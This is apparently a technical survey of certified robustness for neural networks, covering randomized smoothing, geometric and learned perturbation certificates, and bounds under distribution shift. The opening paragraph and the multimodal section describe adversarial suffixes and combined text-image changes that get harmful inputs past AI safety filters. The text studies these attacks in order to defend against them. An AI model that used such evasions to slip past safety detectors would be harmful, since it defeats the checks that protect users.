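Using random token replacement as noise, Chen and colleagues certified a GPT-4o detector against changes to an average of 2.02 tokens on harmful requests from AdvBench. When the attacker can alter only tokens at the end of the prompt, the average for a Llama-3-8B detector was 6.41, well short of the 20-token endings used in their own attacks. Those attacks failed on more than 80% of prompts when the defence replaced tokens at random, but they suspect that the randomness only made successful endings harder to find. Certification used a million noisy copies per prompt, and all the experiments together took about two weeks on eight H800 processors.

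### Text and images together

Some models receive text and an image at once, and an attacker can change both. Certifying each separately is not enough, because each certificate holds only if the other input is unchanged.

Suppose a safety filter receives the 100-word text with 10 words visible and an image with noise of σ = 0.5, and labels 99% of the noisy pairs "unsafe". Moving the image by 1 can reduce this share to 63%, and replacing five words can reduce it to 57%. Neither change alone overturns the verdict, but together they can reduce the share to about 32%, and the filter then lets the input through.

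*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this joint worst case. The image noise makes the calculation easier. With text alone, many noisy texts have the same ratio of probabilities, so there may be no cut-off that matches the observed vote exactly. Continuous image noise spreads these ratios out, so the program only has to search for one number.

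Delattre and colleagues tested the method on memes whose text and image are harmless separately but hateful in combination. A rival method that shows the filter random parts of each meme certified none of them, because the filter still classified too few of the partial copies as unsafe.

They also let the filter block an input when the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds a threshold τ well below one half. If only the image changes, the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), where p is the share of "unsafe" votes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the radius from 1.16 to 1.80. It also causes more false alarms, since the filter then blocks a harmless input whenever more than a tenth of its noisy copies look unsafe.

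### Fewer runs per input

*RRISE* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the number of runs, such as using fewer copies for easy inputs or reusing results from a closely related classifier. It proposes estimating the radius with a surrogate model instead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network near the input, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

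Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduced certification to a single run by accepting a weaker guarantee. A quick test, which they call a proxy, approves or rejects each input, for example by checking whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer collects unlabelled inputs like those the network will receive in use and runs the full smoothing certificate on them once. The developer then raises the threshold until the proxy rarely approves an input that the full certificate rejects.

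The threshold has to allow for attacks that raise the rate of false approvals. Suppose the developer tolerates false approvals on 5% of inputs, for a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5. The simplest calibration, with one noisy copy per input, then allows a rate of only 2.7% on unaltered inputs, because a change of 0.14 can raise the rate from 2.7% to at most 5%. For a radius of 1, the permitted rate would be about 0.013%. Establishing this would take about 7,500 calibration inputs without a single false approval, so the method suits small radii best.

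Zargarbashi and colleagues tested these settings on ImageNet at radius 0.14:

| Method | Share of images certified | Runs to certify | Runs including the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, then full smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

The label still comes from a vote among 50 noisy copies, so the proxy alone reduces the computation for the whole process by a factor of about 39, not 1,950. The combined method certifies slightly more images than full smoothing because it also accepts some that full smoothing would reject. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%.

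### What an average guarantee gives up

Full smoothing certifies each input separately. If it certifies an X-ray, no change within the radius alters the label, and the chance that unlucky noise made this certificate wrong is at most 0.1%. The proxy guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will have their label changed by an attack and still be accepted by the proxy.

The 5% limit is an average, so it doesn't bound the chance of error on a particular X-ray, and the errors may all fall on one small group of patients. It is also a share of all inputs, including those the proxy doesn't approve. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs and 5% of all inputs are false approvals, about 9% of its approvals are wrong. The average is also taken over possible calibration samples, so a developer with an unlucky sample may exceed 5% without knowing it.

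The guarantee covers any change an attacker makes within the radius, but it assumes that the original inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. An attacker who can choose which X-rays to alter could pick those on which the proxy fails. Distribution shift breaks the same assumption, so a proxy calibrated at hospital A is not valid at hospital B, though a full smoothing certificate would be. Hospital B would have to recalibrate the proxy on its own X-rays but would not need to label them.

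## Writing real-world change down as a set of inputs

The certificates described so far cover small changes to pixel values or changes to a few words, and a short formula can define both. No such formula exists for fog on a road, a new X-ray scanner or an unfamiliar dialect. Before a verifier can prove anything about these changes, someone has to specify which inputs they can produce.

Enlarging the ℓ∞ ball around an image to cover a realistic change can also bring in images that need a different label. Take a handwritten digit drawn in white (brightness 1) on black (brightness 0). Moving it sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, so a ball that contains the moved digit needs a radius of 1. That ball contains every possible image, including all the other digits, so a classifier is robust over it only if it gives every image the same label, which makes it useless. The set of inputs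 has to include the moved digit and leave out the other digits.

### Formulas for lighting and rotation

Some changes follow a formula with one or two unknown numbers. To change the brightness of an image, a program adds the same number b to every pixel. The verifier can treat b as the network's only input and check whether the label stays the same for every b between, say, −0.1 and 0.1. All the pixels change together, so this set of images is far smaller than a box in which each pixel varies separately.

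Rotation is harder. To rotate an image by an angle θ, a program turns each new pixel's position back by θ to find where it came from, then averages the four nearest original pixels, giving closer ones more weight. Each new pixel's value therefore follows a curve as θ changes, but CROWN needs straight lines.

Super-DeepG, a program from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, finds such lines. As Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified geometric robustness*, it first samples a few angles and fits a line just below the pixel's values at those angles. The line may still cross the curve between samples, so the program calculates how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change, and lowers the line far enough to rule out a crossing.

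Suppose the gap can change by at most 0.2 per degree, and the program divides a one-degree range into ten equal parts and measures the gap at each midpoint. Every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a midpoint, so the gap at any angle is at most 0.01 smaller than at the nearest midpoint. If the smallest measured gap is zero, lowering the line by 0.01 makes it valid at every angle. With 250 parts, lowering it by 0.0004 is enough.

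Super-DeepG does the same for a line above the curve. It then adds these lines to the network as an extra first layer whose input is the angle, and CROWN bounds the margin as usual. An older program, DeepG, works the same way but solves a separate optimization problem for each pixel. Super-DeepG replaces these problems with direct calculations that a graphics processor can do for all pixels at once.

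Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 handwritten digits, all that the network had classified correctly, for every rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. It took 0.4 seconds per digit, while DeepG took 211. On 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, it certified 65 of the 74 that were correctly classified for rotations of up to 10 degrees. On TinyImageNet, it certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees. These results depend on cutting the range of angles into small pieces, because a curve is closer to a straight line over one degree than over six. With six-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified only 86 of the digits.

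Training can make such proofs easier. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier fast enough to run during training and also used it to verify a network for autonomous driving. Super-DeepG certified 63.1% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees on one of their networks, which had 80.5% accuracy.

Noémie Cohen and colleagues ultimately want to verify networks that find the runway when an aircraft lands. Super-DeepG handles only classification so far, and they name object detection as the next step.

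Randomized smoothing can use such formulas too. In *TSS* (2020), the program adds noise to the transformation instead of the pixels, for instance by shifting each copy of the image a random distance. Two shifts combine into one, just as two changes to a pixel add up, so the usual radius formula still applies. With σ = 10 pixels and 99% of the votes, a certificate would cover shifts of up to 23 pixels. The program has to fill the gap at the edge with reflected image content, because filling it with black would permanently remove part of the image and the shifts would no longer add up. *GSmooth* (2022) extends the method to more complex transformations and gets similar results to *TSS* on simple ones such as blurring and shifting.

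### Moving the camera

Moving a camera changes the image in ways that rotating a photograph cannot reproduce. Near objects shift more than distant ones, and hidden surfaces come into view. Calculating the new image therefore requires a three-dimensional model of the scene.

The MetaRoom benchmark, by Hanjiang Hu and colleagues, provides such models of indoor scenes as dense clouds of points. A program projects the points onto the image for each camera position and records the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches. The verifier must then prove that a network with four or six convolutional layers still recognizes the object, which belongs to one of 20 categories. As with interval bounds, treating each pixel separately makes the set too large, because it includes many images that no camera position would produce.

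The movements in this benchmark are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of a movement of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. By comparison, *M-WAM* (2026) reports that raising a simulated robot's camera by 5 centimetres cut the success rates of existing control models by 39 to 57 percentage points. A new model that uses depth measurements and received updated calibration for the moved camera lost only 6.6 points.

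Five centimetres is 5,000 times the movement in the benchmark. A verifier could cover that distance in small steps, each extending 0.00001 metres either side of its centre, but this would take 2,500 proofs per image for movement in one direction. Covering a cube with sides of five centimetres would take about 16 billion proofs per image, before allowing for rotation.

### Learning the set from examples

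No exact formula describes changes in the weather. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) certifies models against some transformations with known parameters, but acknowledges that distances chosen in advance may not suit changes such as weather patterns or facial expressions.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generative model to define the set instead. They train it on pairs of images, each with a clean image and a changed version of it. During training, one part of the model compresses the difference between the two into a short list of numbers, called a code. A second part, the generator G, learns to reproduce the changed image from the clean image and the code. A third part learns to predict, from the clean image x alone, the mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) of the codes that are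 likely for it. The perturbation set is then

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Here z measures how far a code lies from its mean, in standard deviations, and δ is the radius. At δ = 0, the set contains a single image with a typical amount of change. Larger values of δ add images with weaker, stronger and different versions of that change.

As an illustration, suppose a classifier recognizes a road sign whenever its letters and background differ in brightness by more than 0.3. On a clear day, the letters have brightness 0.2 and the background 0.8. Fog mixes every pixel with light grey, and the code is the share of grey, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The share is then 0.2 + 0.1z, so the difference in brightness is

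0.6 × (1 − (0.2 + 0.1z)) = 0.48 − 0.06z

For δ = 2, the difference never falls below 0.36, so the classifier is provably robust. For δ = 4, the difference can fall to 0.24, so the verifier would find a counterexample. A real generator learns from the pairs how to mix in the fog, and the numbers in its code may not have such a simple meaning.

To verify a classifier f, Wu and colleagues feed it the output of the generator G. The combined network computes f(G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))), where the clean image x is fixed and only z varies. Checking robustness to fog then becomes an ordinary verification problem with few inputs.

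The remaining technical obstacle is that generators usually end with a sigmoid for every pixel, an S-shaped function that keeps the brightness between 0 and 1. Splitting a ReLU's input range once gives the verifier two linear pieces, but a sigmoid's pieces stay curved however often the verifier splits it. Wu and colleagues first bound each sigmoid between two straight lines, then refine this approximation only where a proof fails.

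Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between −2 and 2, and the verifier reports a counterexample in which the sigmoid outputs 0.35 at an input of 0. The true output there is 0.5, so the counterexample is false. The program adds a lower bound made of two straight pieces that meet at 0.5: 0.5 + 0.25x for negative inputs and 0.5 + 0.19x for positive ones. This bound excludes the false counterexample but none of the true curve, and the verifier tries again with it in place. If a counterexample also works with the true sigmoids, the property is false and the search ends.

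On the first pair of networks tested, this refinement raised the average radius the verifier could prove for sheared digits (slanted, as in italic type) from 0.139 to 0.157. It also raised the average running time from 8 to 84 seconds.

### Shear, fog and other learned changes

Wu and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers on the first 100 correctly classified images for each type of change. The verifier had 20 minutes per image, and these are the numbers it certified:

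| Change | Images | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear | Digits (MNIST) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation | Digits (MNIST) | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Scale | Digits (MNIST) | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Brightness | Digits (MNIST) | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Fog | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Blur | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 99 | 94 |

Doubling the radius for shear reduced the number of certified digits from 76 to 4. The rows are hard to compare because each generator has its own code, and δ is measured in standard deviations of that code. The higher figure for fog therefore does not mean that fog is less of a problem than shear.

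These radii also cover only a small part of the change that the generator has learned. If the code were a single number with a normal distribution, 8% of codes would lie within 0.1 standard deviations of the mean and 38% within 0.5. If it had eight such numbers, all eight would be within 0.1 for only about two codes in a billion. The share of images covered may be much larger, because the output of a generator trained on one simple change can depend on only a small part of the code. Even so, a certificate at δ = 0.1 covers only shear that is close to typical.

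With a formula for rotation, users know the range of angles that a certificate covers. Super-DeepG, which uses the formula, certified 98 of 100 digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees. The learned version certified 51 at δ = 0.1, but δ doesn't correspond to a fixed number of degrees. The two results also come from different classifiers, so they don't show which method is better.

Wu and colleagues trained on the expected change using model-based dataset augmentation (MDA), which adds images from a learned model of the change to the training data. In a test on 500 correctly classified digits, MDA raised the share certified against shear at δ = 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%. Two other training methods, which used no information about shear, had nearly the same accuracy on sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%. Their certified shares were 37.0% and 73.8%, a large difference that measuring accuracy alone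 would have missed. Alexander Robey, one of the researchers, includes the study in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), after chapters on using learned models of natural variation for training.

The annual verification competition has a benchmark of this kind, called "Real-world distribution shifts". It still consists of shear applied to handwritten digits, and its networks have fewer than a million parameters. Ladner and colleagues describe it in the same words as *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) did.

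Generators can be larger when the code is short. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition joins a generator of road scenes to a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead. The largest combined network has 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings.

### What the generator leaves out

A proof about the joined network covers every image that the generator can produce within the radius, but not real fog that the generator can't reproduce. Wu and colleagues made the fog in their image pairs with code adapted from a benchmark of artificial corruptions, so their results show that a verifier can handle a learned set, but not that the set matches real weather.

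Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, who proposed learned perturbation sets in 2020, proved a bound on how closely a generator matches real changes if it has trained well enough. With high probability, each real changed image lies within some distance β of an image that the generator produces from a code of length at most α. To cover the real image, a certificate would need a radius δ of at least α, and the classifier would have to tolerate a further change of β. Wu and colleagues warn that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice.

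When verification fails, it produces a counterexample image that people can inspect. The classifier needs work if the image looks like a plausible foggy road, and the generator needs work if it looks like nothing a camera would record. Wu and colleagues want people to repeat this check as the specification develops, much as engineers already do in industrial verification. A successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect, so people can't use this check to find out whether the generator has missed something.

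The pairs can also be hard to collect. Wu and colleagues note that it may be costly to photograph the same street at different times of day. To learn the effect of a new scanner, hospital B would ideally need X-rays of the same patients from both machines, which would expose each patient to extra radiation.

For text, the competition's sentence benchmark builds its sets from examples, without a generator. Its designers alter each sentence by changing characters and words, and have the language model Vicuna reword it. They convert all the versions into lists of 30 numbers and take the smallest box that contains them. Someone could build a box for a dialect in the same way, from sentences its speakers had rewritten. But another speaker's wording may fall outside the box, and most points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

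### Are pixel distances worth certifying?

Despite these alternatives, much research still concerns ℓp distances, the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends this research after setting out three objections to it. The first is that an ℓp ball is too small to cover real attacks, such as putting stickers on a stop sign. The second is that the ball is also too large, because it includes changes to every pixel, which an attacker could make only with complete control of the input. The third is that certified defences have seen little use, while companies deploy models that remain open to attack.

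Mangal and colleagues reply that resisting invisible changes is a minimum requirement. If such a change can alter a network's answer, the network is relying on something that has no meaning for people. They also argue that methods for ℓp balls carry over to other sets, because one can describe a rotation by its angle and put the ball around the angle. The work on rotation and fog supports this, since Super-DeepG uses CROWN on a range of angles and Wu and colleagues verify a ball of codes.

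Another argument is that nobody can formally define when two images mean the same thing. One could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. This objection only partly applies to learned perturbation sets. The generator stays fixed during the proof, so an attacker cannot invalidate the proof for images in the set, but can still choose an image outside it.

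Mangal and colleagues also explain that if certified accuracy over a whole population is 60% at radius ε, no attacker who moves each input by at most ε can push accuracy below 60%. This assumes that inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart and that moving an input by ε never changes its correct label. They consider training with Lipschitz bounds the most promising way to raise certified accuracy, and one of them, Matt Fredrikson, later co-wrote the LipNeXt paper.

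The evidence is mixed for their last argument, that ℓp robustness brings other benefits, including better performance on unfamiliar data. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained models on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind they had not seen. Both empirical and certified robustness carried over, but visual similarity to the training images did not reliably predict how well. In a medical application, training on adversarial examples made robustness carry over much better, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

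*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods which helped against artificial changes gave little or no consistent improvement on shifts in real data. Only training on larger datasets helped broadly, and even 1,000 times more data left most of the accuracy loss in place.

These findings are compatible because Alhamoud and colleagues measured whether a network that resists small changes still does so on new kinds of images, while the 2020 study measured whether a network stays accurate on such images. Hospital B needs accuracy first, and an ℓp certificate from hospital A is weak evidence that the network will be accurate at hospital B. If hospital B is also concerned about tampering with its images, the certificate addresses that risk directly.

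Cullen and colleagues continued the dispute in 2025 with an objection about rotations and translations. Certificates based on formulas now address this objection for both changes, at least on small images.

### Proving safety against a model of the world

The most ambitious proposal is to model everything that affects a system's safety, including the consequences of its actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, combines three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification under the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

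For example, suppose a controller keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line, and the specification allows a deviation of at most 1 metre. In the world model, the controller removes a fifth of the deviation x every second, while wind adds up to 0.1 metres:

new x = 0.8x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1

If the aircraft is within 0.5 metres of the line, it will be at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 metres away a second later. The same argument applies at every later second, so the aircraft never leaves this range. But if real gusts add 0.3 metres, the deviation can grow to nearly 1.5 metres. The proof would still be correct, but only for gusts that add at most 0.1 metres.

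*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore calls for a world model that covers all relevant future effects and, where feasible, overestimates them. The model need not describe the whole world, and a developer may use several models or a probability distribution over them. But overestimating too much can make a proof impossible. In the example, the aircraft can be proved to stay within 1 metre if the model allows for gusts of 0.2 metres, but not if it allows for gusts of 0.25 metres.

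Verifiers can already do this for very small systems. In the cersyve benchmark, each network combines a controller with the equations of motion, and the verifier has to prove that the system cannot leave a safe set of states. The tasks have two to six state variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another benchmark uses a neural network to approximate how a small drone moves, so, as with learned fog, the proofs apply to the approximation and not directly to the drone.

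Specification is harder for larger systems. Wu and colleagues, who modelled only changes to single images, say that mismatches between specification and reality are common and often unavoidable in formal verification. A world model for a pneumonia classifier would have to include what doctors do with the classifier's answers. A world model for a language model that gives medical advice would also have to predict how patients act on what they read.

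## Guaranteeing average accuracy on nearby distributions

A certificate for rotated or foggy images covers changes to a single image. Before hospital B buys a classifier, it also wants to know what share of its future patients the classifier will misdiagnose. Those patients differ as a group from hospital A's, so the guarantee has to cover a set of distributions.

The quantity to bound is the worst-case risk, the highest average loss on any distribution in the uncertainty set:

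max R(Q) over all Q with d(Q, P) ≤ ρ

Here P is hospital A's distribution and ρ is the radius of the set. Training a model to keep this number low is called distributionally robust optimization, which Weber and colleagues trace to a 1958 study of inventory management. The distributions a certificate covers depend heavily on the distance d.

### Three distances between distributions

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose 50% of the X-rays at hospital A and 70% of those at hospital B show pneumonia, but X-rays with pneumonia have the same distribution at both hospitals, as do X-rays without it. The total variation distance is then 0.2.

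Total variation distance gives the simplest certificate, which needs no information about the network beyond its error rate at hospital A. The distance limits how much the probability of any event can differ between hospitals A and B, including the event that the classifier is wrong. If the error rate is p at A, it is therefore at most p plus the distance at B. For example, if the distance is 0.2, a classifier with a 10% error rate at A has an error rate of at most 30% at B.

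The Hellinger distance H compares square roots of probabilities:

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(z)Q(z))

The sum runs over all possible cases z. For the change from 50:50 to 70:30, the sum is √0.35 + √0.15, or about 0.979, so H is about 0.145. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no cases in common.

The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the cases are. It is the smallest average distance you have to move probability to turn P into Q. Suppose hospital B's scanner adds 0.01 to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image. Every X-ray then moves an ℓ2 distance of 1, and the Wasserstein distance is 1. If the scanner changed the X-rays of only one patient in four, chosen at random, the distance would be at most 0.25.

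### An error bound from test results alone

Weber and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, and their argument has a simple geometric form. Each possible case z, meaning an X-ray with its correct label, has its own axis, and P is represented by an arrow whose coordinate on each axis is √P(z). The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so the arrow for any distribution has length 1. The cosine of the angle between the arrows for P and Q is the sum in the formula above, 1 − H². A Hellinger distance of at most ρ therefore means an angle of at most θ, where cos θ = 1 − ρ².

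The classifier gets some cases right and others wrong. If its error rate on P is e, the arrow for P makes an angle a with the space spanned by the axes of the correct cases, where sin² a = e. Turning the arrow by θ can increase that angle to a + θ at most. The error rate on Q is therefore at most

sin²(a + θ)

For a 10% error rate, a is 18.4 degrees. A radius of ρ = 0.1 allows a turn of 8.1 degrees. The total is 26.5 degrees, which corresponds to an error rate of about 20%.

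The proof uses a Gram matrix, a table of the inner products between several vectors. The determinant of such a table is never negative. For three arrows of length 1, this implies that the angle between the first and the third cannot exceed the sum of the other two angles. Weber and colleagues apply the rule to the arrows for Q and P and to a third vector, which they get by multiplying each coordinate of P's arrow by the gap between the loss on that case and the maximum loss M. Their theorem therefore covers any loss between 0 and M. With μ for the average loss on P, v for its variance and s = ρ²(2 − ρ²), it reads:

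R(Q) ≤ μ + 2√(s(1 − s)v) + s(M − μ − v/(M − μ))

The formula holds up to a maximum ρ, beyond which the only safe bound is M. The bound approaches the true average loss as ρ approaches zero, and for a given average loss, it is lower when the loss varies less from case to case. Suppose M is 1 and a model has a loss of 0.1 on every case. At ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.118. A classifier that is right on 90% of cases and completely wrong on the rest has the same average loss, but its bound is 0.20, because a shift can make the bad cases more common. Even the first model's bound is above 0.1, since Q may include cases that never occur under P.

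For the error rate, the bound depends only on ρ and the error rate on P, so one table serves for networks of every size:

| Error rate on P | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | Bound reaches 100% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 25% | 54% | ρ = 0.95 |
| 10% | 20% | 46% | 75% | ρ = 0.83 |
| 20% | 32% | 60% | 86% | ρ = 0.74 |

Low error rates grow fastest in relative terms. A radius of 0.1 doubles a 10% error rate but multiplies a 1% error rate by nearly six.

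Weber and colleagues also bound the AUC, which is measured on pairs of one diseased and one healthy case. Both cases may come from shifted distributions, so the radius for the pair is larger than ρ, at √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)). When ρ = 0.1, the pair's radius is 0.14, and an AUC of 0.95 can fall to 0.83.

### From a test set to a certificate

Hospital A knows its error rate only from a sample, so Weber and colleagues compute upper limits on the average loss and its variance that hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, and insert them into the theorem. Drawing the uncertainty set around the sample would not work, because every continuous distribution is at Hellinger distance 1 from a finite set of points.

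Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 test images. At 99% confidence, its error rate is at most 11.6%, and the standard deviation of its loss is at most 0.333, compared with the measured 0.300. The bound at ρ = 0.1 then rises from 20.0% to about 22.4%. The correct finite-sample formula follows from the inequalities in the paper's appendix. The printed corollary omits part of the allowance for the average loss, which is 1.6 percentage points in this example. At ρ = 0, the corollary returns the measured error rate, which cannot be an upper limit with 99% confidence.

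The computation needs only the losses on a test set, so it works for networks that no verifier can handle. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet. For text, they used a BERT model on 2,000 Yelp reviews and a DeBERTa model on 10,000 examples from SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are logically related. They plot the certificates, which all hold with 99% confidence, against ρ. Apart from the allowance for sampling, the upper limits on the error rate follow the formula used for the table.

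To see how loose the bounds are, they generated 100,000 random class mixes for CIFAR-10 and for Yelp. Some mixes left out existing classes and others included new ones. The measured error rates all stayed within the bounds, but there was a clear gap between the rates and the bounds.

Part of this gap arises because the uncertainty set includes every kind of shift of a given size. For the change from 50:50 to 70:30, a 10% error rate gives a bound of 25%. If only the class mix changes, the error rate cannot exceed 14%. It would reach 14% if all the errors were on the class that became more common, which would have a 20% error rate. The two hospitals in the first example of label shift had pneumonia rates of one in five and one in fifty, so ρ is about 0.23 and the bound is 36%, while the total variation bound is 28%. The actual error rate would stay at 10%, because that classifier was wrong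 on 10% of both sick and healthy patients.

### When the data are new

The bound can also be nearly exact, as an experiment with coloured digits shows. Weber and colleagues coloured the digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red, and trained a network to tell the two groups apart, which it learned to do by relying on the colour. They then swapped the colours in a growing share of the test images, and the network failed on those. When the share of unchanged images is γ, the Hellinger distance is √(1 − √γ). For a network that makes no errors on the original colours, the theorem gives a maximum error rate of 1 − γ, which is the actual error rate if the network gets every swapped image wrong.

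When all the colours are swapped, ρ is 1 and the bound is 100%. That is correct here, but ρ would also be 1 if the change had been harmless. Suppose the corner pixel always has an even brightness value at hospital A and an odd one at hospital B. No image can then come from both hospitals, so the Hellinger and total variation distances are both 1. A new scanner could easily cause such a difference in every X-ray, and the certificate would then give no information about hospital B.

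The certificate is more useful when only some of the data are new. If 10% of hospital B's X-rays come from an unfamiliar scanner and the rest are like hospital A's, the total variation distance is at most 0.1. A classifier with a 10% error rate at hospital A then has an error rate of at most 20% at hospital B, even if it fails on every image from the unfamiliar scanner.

### Randomizing the input

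In *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) object to the Hellinger and total variation distances for this reason. They use the Wasserstein distance, which stays small if every image changes only slightly. They alter each input at random before classifying it, so that their guarantee needs no assumptions about the network.

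The developer first chooses a family of transformations, such as changes in colour, in which a parameter vector sets the size of each change. Applying two transformations in a row must be equivalent to applying a single one whose parameters are the sum of theirs. The distance between two images is the size of the smallest parameter vector whose transformation turns one into the other. If no transformation does this, or if the images have different correct labels, the distance is infinite.

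In use, the randomized classifier applies one random transformation to each input and runs the underlying classifier once on the result. Let ε be the Wasserstein distance between the original and the shifted data. Kumar and colleagues prove that its accuracy on the shifted data differs from its accuracy on the original data by at most ψ(ε), where the function ψ depends only on the random transformation.

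The proof begins with a single image and its shifted version. The program changes each one randomly, which gives a cloud of possible inputs, and the two clouds overlap if the shift is small compared with the random changes. By the same argument as for a failure rate p, the probability of a correct answer can differ between the two images by at most the total variation distance between their clouds. Kumar and colleagues bound this distance by ψ(d), where d is the size of the shift, and then average over all pairs of images. Since ψ is concave (it rises ever more slowly), the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ(ε), where ε is the average shift.

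If the random parameters come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ is again the standard normal probability. An average shift of 0.25σ costs at most 10 percentage points of accuracy, and an average shift of σ costs at most 38. These limits hold however the shift is spread over the images, but an uneven spread can do much less damage. If one image in 40 moves by 10σ and the others stay where they are, the average is again 0.25σ, but the maximum loss is only 2.5 points.

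To compute a certificate, the developer classifies a labelled sample from the original distribution, applying one random transformation to each image. A Clopper-Pearson bound gives a lower limit on the accuracy, and subtracting ψ(ε) gives the certified accuracy. Kumar and colleagues certified an entire model in about 25 seconds, using 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence. Randomized smoothing for single inputs needs about as many runs of the model to certify one image. But the new guarantee covers only the average, and the program may give the same X-ray different labels if it classifies it twice.

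### Colour, hue and brightness

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with a ResNet-110 network. In their family of colour shifts, a parameter of 1 doubles the intensity of the red, green or blue channel and −1 halves it. The program then rescales the image so that its highest value is 1.

Doubling one channel in every image could lower average accuracy by up to 47 points with σ = 0.8, but by at most 4 with σ = 10, a value the paper also uses. However, noise that strong typically makes one channel hundreds of times brighter than the next, so the network's input is little more than a single channel.

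A second version is designed to use this effect. It picks one of the three channels at random, scales it to a maximum of 1 and sets the other two to zero. A colour shift only multiplies each channel by a constant, and the scaling removes that constant, so the network receives the same input with or without the shift. ψ is therefore zero, and the certified accuracy is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

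The same idea works for hue, measured as an angle on a colour wheel. If the program rotates every image's hue by a random angle between −180 and 180 degrees, any previous rotation does not change the distribution of the result. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a certified accuracy of 87.9% for all hue shifts.

Brightness and saturation have no such natural limit, so the guarantee weakens as the shift grows. Kumar and colleagues draw both parameters uniformly between 0 and a, which gives ψ(ε) = ε/a until ψ reaches 1. With a = 12, one of the values they used, an average shift of 1 lowers average accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points. A brightness shift of 1 adds the image's average brightness to every pixel before rescaling, so the change is easy to see.

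In these tests, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network on randomly shifted images. For small shifts, it was fairly close to the measured accuracy of a network trained with the same kinds of changes. Results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, followed similar trends.

### Attackers with an average budget

A distribution can also shift because an attacker changes the images. Certificates for single inputs assume a limit on the change to each image, but an attacker might change a few images a lot and leave the rest alone. Kumar and colleagues cover this case by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels and measuring ℓ2 distance. The Wasserstein distance is then at most the average size of the attacker's changes.

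One attack finds the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image and skips images that would need too large a change. On CIFAR-10, the randomized classifier's certified accuracy was well above the accuracy of an undefended network under this attack.

Certificates for single inputs also imply a guarantee on average accuracy. If an attacker moves images by 0.1 on average, at most a tenth of them can move by 1 or more. A classifier with a certified accuracy of 64% at radius 1 therefore keeps at least 54% accuracy, however the attacker distributes the changes.

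The theorem limits the difference in accuracy in both directions, so tests on altered data can also give a guarantee about the original data. Kumar and colleagues apply this to "unlearnable" datasets, whose publishers alter photographs slightly so that a network trained on them does badly on ordinary photographs. If the changes average at most 0.1 in size, and a developer trains and tests a randomized classifier with σ = 0.4 on such data, its accuracy on ordinary photographs is at most 10 percentage points lower than on the altered test images. The guarantee requires the publisher to alter each photograph independently. The classifier's random noise also reduced accuracy substantially.

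### Methods that need smooth models

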